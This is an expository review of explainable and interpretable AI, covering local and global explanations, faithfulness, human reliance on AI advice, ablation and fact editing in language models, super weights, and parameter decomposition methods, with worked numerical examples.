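# Understandable AI: explaining model parameters and agent decisions for human-AI cooperation

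## What is explained, and what cooperation needs from it

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. Some of its methods try to establish what a system's parameters, the numbers inside it, do individually or in groups. Others try to establish why a system made one particular decision and not another, such as taking a certain route or refusing a loan. A person who works with an AI system may need either kind of knowledge, and having one does not provide the other.

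*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) dates explainability in computing back to expert systems of the early 1980s such as MYCIN, which encoded a chain of reasoning explicitly. Early explanations were traces of that reasoning, and they suited the system's builders best. Most AI systems today use neural networks, which contain no such chain to print out.

### Parameters, activations, agents

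A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or codes that stand for words, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sums. It repeats this layer after layer until it reaches an output. The numbers it multiplies by are the network's parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm called gradient descent measures how far the network's outputs fall short, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the shortfall, and repeats this many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Activations are the values the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every input. A neuron is one position in a layer and holds one activation at a time.

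People choose some of a system's numbers themselves, and these are designer settings.

An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in pursuit of a goal: a chess program, a delivery robot, a language model that books a trip by operating websites. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, designers express the goal as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. Many such agents keep an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. This is the Q-value:

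Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The r's are the successive rewards. The designer sets the discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less. An agent with good Q-values can take the action with the highest one. Other agents have no Q-values, only a network that turns the situation directly into a probability for each action.

### A choice that can be read exactly

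Suppose a delivery robot scores every route by this formula:

score = −(minutes) − w × (accident risk)

The robot takes the route with the highest score. The designer sets w, the number of points an accident subtracts from the score when each minute subtracts one point. With no discounting, the score equals the route's Q-value. Two routes lead to today's address.

| Route | Minutes | Risk | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 8 | Score, w = 10 |
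|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 0.3 | −5.5 | −6.4 | −7 |
| Long | 6 | 0.05 | −6.25 | −6.4 | −6.5 |

The firm has set w to 10, so the robot takes the long route. The detour adds 2 minutes, which loses 2 points, but it lowers the risk by 0.25, which gains 2.5 points at w = 10. This answer is complete, and it compares the route taken with the route rejected. Rosenfeld and Richardson cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for the view that every explanation makes such a comparison, answering why one possibility occurred and not the others.

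The effect of w is a rule that applies to any pair of routes. The robot accepts a slower route whenever w is greater than the extra minutes divided by the risk avoided. Today that ratio is 2/0.25 = 8, so the robot would take the short route if w were below 8. On a different pair of streets, where the detour adds 3 minutes and avoids only 0.1 of risk, the ratio is 30, and the same robot with the same w takes the short route.

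Neither answer can be worked out from the other alone. Someone who knows today's times and risks and sees the robot's choice can infer only that w is at least 8. An engineer who knows that w is 10 but has not seen today's times and risks cannot explain why the robot took the longer route. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation of one outcome local and an explanation of all outcomes global. An explanation of a parameter is usually global, but a global explanation need not mention parameters. It could instead describe the streets on which the robot tends to take detours.

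### Why a network's weights resist this reading

The example works because w appears once, multiplies a named quantity, and has the same effect whatever the rest of the system does. A weight in a large network has none of these properties.

A single neuron might compute max(0, ax + by), where x and y are its inputs and a and b are its weights. If both inputs are 1 and b is −3, raising a from 1 to 2 changes nothing, because the sum goes from −2 to −1 and the neuron outputs 0 either way. If b is 0 instead, the same change doubles the output. So we can't tell what a does without knowing b and the inputs. In a network with billions of weights, x and y also depend on earlier weights, and later weights determine what effect the output has.

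The quantities that the weights multiply often have no name either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, reports that single neurons commonly respond to several concepts that seem to have nothing to do with one another. A leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share. Two neurons are enough to show how. Give three features the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. When one feature occurs alone, a later neuron can detect it by looking along its direction, where it measures 1 and each of the other two measures −½. But the first neuron's activation is non-zero for all three, and any weight attached to that neuron therefore affects all three. (The arrangement has a price. If all three features occur at once they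 cancel to zero, so it pays only when they seldom coincide.)

It is not settled how far superposition explains why neurons have several meanings. According to the same review, a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition, which ordinary network designs permit but do not require. Researchers have also stopped expecting individual weights to mean much. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long list and looks for mechanisms as patterns across it, so a mechanism may involve many weights and share them with other mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this approach to language models, as an alternative to the more common study of activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists which units to divide a network into as a question that is still unanswered.

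### Faithful and convincing

If nobody can read the mechanism directly, people have to depend on an account of it, which may be wrong. For example, the robot's display might show the message "Long route: lighter traffic". A waiting customer would probably accept this explanation, but it is false because the formula doesn't include traffic.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge reads such an explanation alongside a forecast of reoffending and mistakes it for the model's actual reasoning.

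Better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly decided its verdict. It highlights random meaningful words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those verdicts, and make better decisions than before, even though every highlight misstates what determined the verdict. A reader's approval isn't evidence of faithfulness either, because someone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

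The evidence has to come from the model itself. One minimal check, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from earlier work, is to replace the model's weights with random ones and rerun the explanation method. If the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on those weights. Passing this check proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because it is an approximation and loses information. They propose that researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or not. In the robot example, "the long route was safer" is true but leaves out that at w = 7 safety would not have been enough.

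One way around the difficulty is to build a model that people can read. *Guest Editorial* (2024), which introduced a journal issue on the subject, reserves the word "interpretable" for models built under constraints that make them easier to understand, and "explainable" for methods that explain a black box from outside. The robot's formula is readable by design, and so is a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions ending in a verdict. In both, the calculation that makes the choice is also the explanation. A deep network needs a separate tool to explain its decisions afterward, and that explanation may be unfaithful.

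However, the label alone does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful or that people can understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each word of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on their faithfulness. A formula like the robot's but with ten thousand terms would be faithful, but nobody could understand it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also leaves open whether developers can train networks to be readable without losing much performance.

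### What a partner could gain

A person who works with the robot could use an explanation to predict what it will do. Someone who understands the rule about extra minutes and avoided risk has a mental model of how the robot behaves. Researchers can test that model by describing new streets and asking the person which way the robot will go.

Explanations could also show when to overrule the system. Suppose the city repaired a dangerous junction on the short route last week, and the true risk is now 0.1. The short route should then score −5 and be chosen. A dispatcher who sees that the robot used a risk of 0.3 can spot the outdated figure and send the robot the short way, but knowing w would not help her do this.

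To correct the robot permanently, the dispatcher does need to know what w does. If the whole fleet is too cautious, the remedy is to lower w. Setting it to 7 changes today's choice, but it also changes the choice for every pair of streets whose ratio is between 7 and 10, including some where she was content with the detour.

Finally, people might learn from the system. A new dispatcher who has always sent her human couriers down the short road may stop when she sees the figure of 0.3. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) suggests that where a model clearly outperforms people, an explanation could teach them patterns that they then use without the model.

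These uses require different things of an explanation. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. An after-the-fact rationalisation can do this if its steps are checkable, while a printout of a large linear model's weights cannot, even though it is completely faithful. This seems right for a single decision, but it does not hold for correction, where an engineer who trusts an unfaithful explanation will change the wrong parameter. An unfaithful explanation also supports prediction only by luck.

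In the 2024 editorial *From explainable artificial intelligence (xAI) to understandable artificial intelligence (uAI)*, Abbass, Crockett and colleagues argue that the goal should be the user's understanding rather than the explanation itself. The distinction matters because two people can look at the same display and form different ideas of the system. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) offer a way to test understanding by defining it in terms of what a person can do. An experiment can measure whether someone is able to predict, overrule and correct the system.

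### Reliance and synergy

Much research on human-AI cooperation studies a simple arrangement in which an AI system advises and a person decides. Suppose a dispatcher has to predict whether each of 100 parcels will arrive on time. Working alone, the dispatcher gets 70 right and the AI gets 80 right. With the AI's advice, the dispatcher gets 77 right.

Whether this is a success depends on whether the team is compared with the dispatcher or with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses the term "human augmentation" for an improvement over the human alone, which here is 7 points. Human-AI synergy is the team's performance minus that of the better of the two working alone. Here it is 77 − 80 = −3 points, so the firm would have had more correct forecasts by using the AI alone.

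To see where the points went, one needs the dispatcher's answer before the advice as well as after it. The 77 could have come about like this:

| First answer | AI's advice | Parcels | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 14 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The dispatcher rejected good advice 8 times (under-reliance) and gave up a correct answer for bad advice 9 times (over-reliance). Without these mistakes, the team would have reached 94%.

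*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures reliance using only the two middle rows, because in the other rows the AI confirms what the person already thought. It calculates how often the person switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice (16 of 24) and how often the person kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice (5 of 14). An older method also counts the six parcels that both got wrong as over-reliance, which makes 15 cases instead of 9. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the first method, ten used the older one, and two used a third, so figures for "over-reliance" from different experiments may not be comparable. Reliance is something people do, whereas trust is an attitude, so a client can distrust a bank adviser and still judge it best to take the advice.

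Fok and Weld object to scoring reliance by outcomes. Two loan applications may be identical in every recorded detail and receive the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. The same response to the advice is then scored as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would instead judge reliance by whether the person deferred to whichever party could be expected to do better. This is fairer to the person, but it requires a judgment about what the person could have known, while scoring by outcomes requires only the correct answers.

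Even when people rely on an AI only when it is right, the team's accuracy still depends on how accurate they are alone. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI is right 10% of the time and its users can always tell when it is right. A user who is 80% accurate alone reaches 82% with the AI, and one who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

A team that always follows the AI scores exactly what the AI scores, so it cannot achieve synergy. Synergy requires AI errors that a person can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the AI's errors follow no pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the AI, without looking at individual cases. An explanation could help if it reveals a pattern in the errors.

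In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%, a synergy of 9 points. The same experimenters used the same design on fake hotel reviews, where people alone managed 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. The hotel-review result is closer to the average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's update covering 420 papers on generative AI, found that on average teams beat people working alone but, in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, did worse than whichever was better, people or the AI.

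## Testing the effect of one parameter at a time

Anyone who has a copy of a large network can change one of its weights and measure the effect, even though nobody can read that weight the way an engineer reads w in the delivery robot's formula. Nudging a weight, deleting it and giving it a new value are different experiments that support different conclusions.

### Gradients, ablation and editing

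The gradient of a network's loss (its measured error) with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Calculating it takes the network, some inputs and their correct answers. One run forward through the network and one run backward give the gradients for all the weights, which makes this the cheapest of the tests. Researchers can also take the gradient of a single output instead of the loss. If a weight's gradient is 0.3, raising the weight by 0.01 should raise the loss by about 0.003. When several weights change together, the estimated effects add up:

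change in loss ≈ g₁Δw₁ + g₂Δw₂ + …

Each g is the gradient for one weight, and each Δw is the change in that weight. Halving all the changes cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so the estimate is good for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. A gradient therefore describes the effect of small changes from the weight's present value, on the inputs used to compute it.

The gradient at a single setting can miss a parameter's influence. For a neuron that computes max(0, ax + by), with both inputs at 1, a = 1 and b = −3, the output is 0 and its gradient with respect to a is also 0. Yet raising a to 5 gives an output of 2.

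In an ablation, the researcher sets one weight or a group of weights to zero, runs the network on a set of inputs and compares its score with the original score. The difference shows how much the network's performance on those inputs depends on those weights when the rest of the network is unchanged, but not what the weights do. Zero is also only one possible replacement value, and some of the drop in score may occur because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

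Ablation takes a new run for every weight or group of weights, so researchers often estimate the effect of removing a weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* uses such estimates for groups of weights, because an exact answer would take one run for every combination of removed groups, which is more than a million runs for 20 groups. Like any gradient, the estimate can be wrong about large changes. If a = 4 and b = −3 in the neuron above, the output is 1 and the gradient with respect to a is 1, so the estimated drop in output from removing a is 4. The actual drop is 1, because the neuron's output cannot go below 0.

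Editing gives weights new values in order to produce a particular behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a method called ROME, which changes a fact that a language model has learned. It treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. The activations for "Paris" form a key k, and the product Wk is a value that helps later layers produce "France". To make the model answer "Italy" instead, ROME first finds a value v* that leads to that answer, then changes the matrix so that the key produces v*. The simplest change that does this is:

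new W = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*, and any key at right angles to k gives the same result as before. Keys for other subjects are rarely at exact right angles to k, so ROME also uses statistics from many other subjects.

Hase and colleagues score an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieves. If the probability of "Italy" rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the rewrite score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. They also check whether the model gives the new answer when the prompt is worded differently, and whether it still says Marseille is in France. If an edit does well on all these checks, changing those weights was enough to produce the new answer, but the old answer may have been stored elsewhere.

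### Redundancy and cancellation

Changing one part of a network at a time can mislead even when the measurement is exact, because parts can be redundant. Suppose the network's output is the larger of two signals, A and B, and both equal 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so two separate ablations would suggest that neither matters, but removing both takes the output to 0.

Cancellation has the opposite pattern. If A contributes +5 and B contributes −5, the output is 0. Removing either one changes the output by 5, but removing both leaves it at 0, so the pair appears to do nothing.

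The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture, accounts for every combination of parts. To calculate it, we remove all the parts, add them back one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In the redundant case, the signal added first raises the output by 1 and the other changes nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. In the cancelling case, A adds 5 and B subtracts 5 in either order, so their values are +5 and −5. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all the parts and the output with none.

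| How the output is formed | Output | Without A | Without B | Without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum of A = 0.5 and B = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Product of A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Sum of A = 5 and B = −5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | +5 and −5 |

The table also shows that two signals each get a Shapley value of 0.5 whether they are interchangeable, contribute half each, or are useless without each other. An engineer who wants to know whether it is safe to delete A therefore needs the "Without A" column. Calculating the Shapley value exactly also takes a lot of computation, since n parts have 2ⁿ combinations, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of orders.

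Both patterns occur in real language models. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied models that carry out a long calculation correctly except for one plus or minus sign. In all five models they examined closely, the last quarter of the layers mostly determines the sign. In Qwen-2.5-72B, two of these layers push toward minus whether or not a minus is correct. A layer between them pushes toward plus, most strongly when the model writes a plus. In those cases, the finished answer does not show the push toward minus. Errors appear when nothing opposes that push.

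In Phi-4, the redundant case, about 15 layers contribute to the sign. Agarwal and colleagues tried to reverse wrong signs by subtracting from the activations the pattern that separates minus from plus. This reversed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B on a set of calculus problems, but almost none in Phi-4. Redundancy may not be the only reason, because the margin between the chosen sign and the alternative is also several times larger in Phi-4 than in Llama. The experiment changed activations, not weights, but editing the weights of one or two layers would probably be similarly ineffective in Phi-4.

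### Super weights

Despite so much redundancy, a single weight among billions can matter a great deal. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on Wikipedia articles. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Yu and colleagues found between one and six of these "super weights" in each model they list.

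The ablation alone does not explain why the damage is so great, so the researchers traced the weight's effect through the network. The weight multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one, which persists through all the later layers. Without the weight, the model gives far more probability to common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's first choice is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation while leaving the weight deleted raised average accuracy only to about 50%, so the loss of that activation accounts for less than half of the damage. The model needs the super weight to write, but that is not evidence that its ability to write is located there.

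*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirms the finding for the original models but not for language models in general. Deleting the published super weights caused perplexity collapse in all five models tested, but deleting the two largest candidate weights in five other models had no effect. Those other five may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues chose the candidates by size. Yu and colleagues instead look for spikes in the activations, and had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight.

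The size of the damage also depends on the metric. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence may still give the right option a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones.

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few experts made Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 repeat themselves and lose their ability to reason. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single weights with the same effect, known as super weights, in several such models. He found them only in a Qwen3 model, inside the same experts the earlier paper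 identified. The other models also had activation spikes, but deleting the suspect weights did little. Wesel's tests were informal. He guesses that most of these designs spread influence too widely for a super weight to form, but this is untested.

The weights a network cannot do without are not necessarily good ones to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights of OLMo-1B that they ranked highest by size and left the rest fixed. Accuracy on four-choice questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. The result for random weights comes from a single training run. Also, Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so most of the 4,096 top-ranked weights were merely large.

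### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change a fact is the place where the network stores it, as many researchers had assumed. They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which works on activations. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. One then repeats the noisy run but restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers are taken to carry.

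Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. The tracing result explained 1.6% on its own, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, so these percentages need some care. But the result also held for other editing methods, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. In these experiments the choice of layer typically explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, so it can change a fact even where the model does not store it.

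Most of the later work agrees. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which causal tracing points to different layers for different wordings of one fact, such as layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by trying them. Even a well-placed edit was less reliable in these models when the new answer was several tokens long.

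Some evidence does favour editing the traced layers. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images as well as text, editing the traced layers beat editing the last three layers on most measures. On one measure of how well the edits generalise, the traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9. But the last layers are a weak comparison, because ROME did worst at the last layer in GPT-J.

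Even a method that locates facts more accurately than tracing may not find the right place to edit. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in known parts of a model and then tried to make the model forget them. Their method for locating the facts scored 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, worked better for 35 of the 36, so always choosing the adapter would have been right almost every time, regardless of where the fact was stored.

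Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, came to a similar rule for editing facts. For a given model, editing one fixed layer often works nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On a difficult set of biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 0.83 with the fixed layer, 0.89 with the best layer for each fact and 0.69 with layers chosen by causal tracing. Datta and colleagues find the fixed layer from gradients, without trial edits. Qian and colleagues also use gradients, to estimate how much forgetting an update to each group of weights would cause and how much other knowledge it would damage. Both methods estimate the effect of the intended change rather than finding where the fact is stored. This seems the better approach for correcting a model, although it reveals less about how the model works.

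### Settings that people choose

Designers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Testing one usually means training the system again. Suppose a team trains an agent with two learning rates and two discount factors and gets these scores:

| | Discount factor 0.90 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 60 | 80 |
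| High learning rate | 50 | 50 |

A common way to assign importance to the settings is to split the variance of the scores, which here is 150 around a mean of 60. The two learning rates have average scores of 70 and 50, each 10 away from the mean, so the learning rate accounts for 10² = 100. The two discount factors have average scores of 55 and 65, so the discount factor accounts for 5² = 25. The remaining 25 comes from the interaction between the two settings, because the discount factor makes a difference only when the learning rate is low. The learning rate therefore accounts for about 67% of the variance, and the discount factor and the interaction for about 17% each.

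These shares depend on which values the team tested as well as on the settings themselves. If the team had tried only the low learning rate, the discount factor would have accounted for all of the variance, and if it had tried only the high one, the scores would not have varied. Training also involves chance, so the team would need several runs of each combination to separate the effect of a setting from luck. When there are many settings, researchers usually train with a sample of the combinations, fit a model that predicts the scores of the rest, and split the variance of its predictions among the settings.

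Simple arithmetic shows how the discount factor, γ, changes an agent's choice. Suppose an agent can take 6 points now or wait five steps for 10 points. Waiting is worth 10γ⁵. At γ = 0.90 that is 5.9, so the agent takes the 6 points. At γ = 0.95 it is 7.7, so the agent waits. The choice switches at about γ = 0.903, where 10γ⁵ = 6.

Testing one change at a time can miss this switch. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the value of waiting from 7.7 to 9.5 but does not change the agent's choice. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only about 0.3 to that value but reverses the choice. The γ at which the choice switches also depends on the delay. If the 10 points were twenty steps away, they would be worth 3.6 at γ = 0.95, and the agent would take the 6 points instead.

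The calculation assumes that the agent knows the rewards and values them correctly. A trained agent has only estimates, and its Q-values already include the discount factor from training. The delivery robot responds to a new w immediately, but an agent with learned Q-values normally needs more training before a new discount factor affects what it does.

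## Splitting a network's parameters into parts with separate roles

Before researchers can ablate or edit a group of weights, they have to decide which weights belong together. Testing weights one at a time is unreliable because weights can be redundant or cancel each other out, and there are too many possible groups to test them all. Parameter decomposition finds the groups by training. It splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and adjusts the split until each input needs only a few parts and removing any of the others barely changes the output.

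### Rank-one pieces

Current versions of the method build these parts from rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is a column of numbers U multiplied by a row of numbers Vᵀ. Given activations x, it computes Vᵀx, which measures how far x points along V, and outputs U multiplied by that number. V therefore determines which inputs the matrix responds to, and U determines what it adds to the output. If x is at right angles to V, the matrix outputs zero, so deleting it makes no difference on that input.

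Take a matrix with the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose the only activations that ever reach it are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

| | Rows | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Piece A | (2, 2), (2, 2) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Piece B | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Each input needs only one piece. The top-left weight, 3, is the sum of 2 from A and 1 from B, so examining that weight alone would reveal neither role. Splitting the matrix by rows also gives two rank-one matrices that add up to the whole, but then each input needs both. If the activations were usually (1, 0) or (0, 1), the best pieces would be the matrix's two columns. The right split therefore depends on the network's inputs as well as its weights.

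A standard technique, singular value decomposition, would find A and B here. But it never gives more pieces than the matrix has rows, and its pieces are always at right angles to one another. A matrix can have more roles than rows, as when three features share two neurons, so parameter decomposition allows more pieces than rows. It also evaluates each piece by its effect on the network's final output, rather than on the output of one matrix.

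### From gradients to random removal

The idea comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), which looks for mechanisms in the form of patterns across all the weights. If one such pattern stores the fact that the sky is blue, weakening it should change the output on inputs that depend on that fact, and deleting it should not affect the output on any other input.

The paper's method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with a set of components that each cover the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output. Further penalties pull the sum of the components toward the original weights and encourage each component to have low rank and involve few layers. The method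 recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why the earlier method could not scale much further. Each component took as much memory as the entire network. Researchers had to choose k, the number of components active on each input, in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms an input uses in a real network. The method also found the right answer only for a narrow range of settings, and it relied on gradients, which often poorly predict the effect of removing a component.

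The stochastic method, from June 2025, addresses all three problems. Each piece is a rank-one matrix inside a single weight matrix, so for a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns it takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. In place of k and the gradients, small auxiliary networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance on each input as a number g between 0 and 1. Training tests these predictions by multiplying every piece by a random number between g and 1 and checking whether the output is still right. This leaves a piece with g = 1 unchanged, while a piece with g = 0 may be removed, kept whole or scaled to anything in between, and the output has to stay the same. A penalty pushes g toward 0, so it should stay high only where removing the piece would make the output worse.

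Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the mechanisms of all three earlier toy networks and of two harder ones on which the attribution-based method had failed. They already knew the mechanisms in each network, so the results did not show how well the method would work on a language model. Each piece is confined to one matrix, so if a mechanism spans several matrices, researchers have to group its pieces afterward.

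### The adversarial method

Random removal missed some faults. Suppose 20 pieces have g = 0 on some input, and ten of them each raise a certain score by 1 while the other ten each lower it by 1. The effects cancel when all 20 are present. Random multipliers typically shift the score by about 1.3, but removing exactly the ten that lower it shifts it by 10. A decomposition can therefore pass thousands of random tests and still contain such a fault.

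*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026) therefore adds a search for the worst combination. Its method is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ UVᵀ + Δ

The sum runs over all the pieces of that matrix, and Δ is whatever they fail to reproduce, so the equation holds exactly. At every token position, an auxiliary network predicts g for every piece. The multiplier, or mask, for a piece is

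m = g + (1 − g)r

Here r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the output should also survive its removal. The network then runs with Σ mUVᵀ, plus a masked Δ, in place of W. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the worst masks the search finds | Makes unimportant pieces removable in any combination |
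| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | Keeps training from stalling early and protects average performance |
| Importance minimality | High values of g | Makes each input depend on few pieces |
| Frequency minimality | High values of g, more heavily for pieces that matter often | Separates unrelated roles that share a piece |
| Size of Δ | Squared entries of Δ | Makes the pieces themselves add up to the original weights |

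The frequency term encourages the method to split a rank-one piece that holds two unrelated roles. If the roles never occur together, splitting the piece would not reduce the number of pieces needed on any input. The term therefore adds a penalty for each piece of about s × log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of positions at which the piece matters. One piece that matters at four positions has a penalty of 9.3. Two pieces that each matter at two positions have a combined penalty of 6.3, so splitting lowers the total. The term does not always work, and the researchers saw signs that some pieces still had two roles.

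Unimportant pieces must be removable in any combination, not just all at once, so that the pieces reflect the network's actual computation. Without this requirement, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, build it to give the right output for that text, and mark it unimportant for all the others. Using one piece at a time would then reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the network works. The requirement rules this out because switching on some of the other pieces would change the output. It also means that two pieces that cancel each other both count as important, since removing only one of them changes the output.

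However, the requirement can be too strict. When features share neurons, mechanisms that an input does not use still add a little random noise, which mostly averages out. The 20 pieces above could be harmless noise of this kind, and a search free to pick the ten negative ones would make a good decomposition score badly. The researchers therefore score a decomposition by making the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that the values cannot be tailored to the noise in any single text.

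Judging by its published dimensions, the auxiliary network that predicts g has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model in the main experiment. The masks test its predictions, but the list of pieces that matter on a given input still comes from a network that nobody has explained.

### What the pieces reproduce

The researchers trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters on The Pile, a large public collection of text. They then decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, but not the two matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of the pieces in use (about 2%) have an importance above zero at a given token position.

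Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. One responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, another to words that describe a position in time. The method also works on attention layers, which control which earlier tokens a model draws information from. These layers contain several parallel units called heads, which researchers have usually studied one by one. VPD found two pieces in the second layer that together direct attention to the most recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of them sharply reduced that attention, while removing most of the comparable pieces had little effect.

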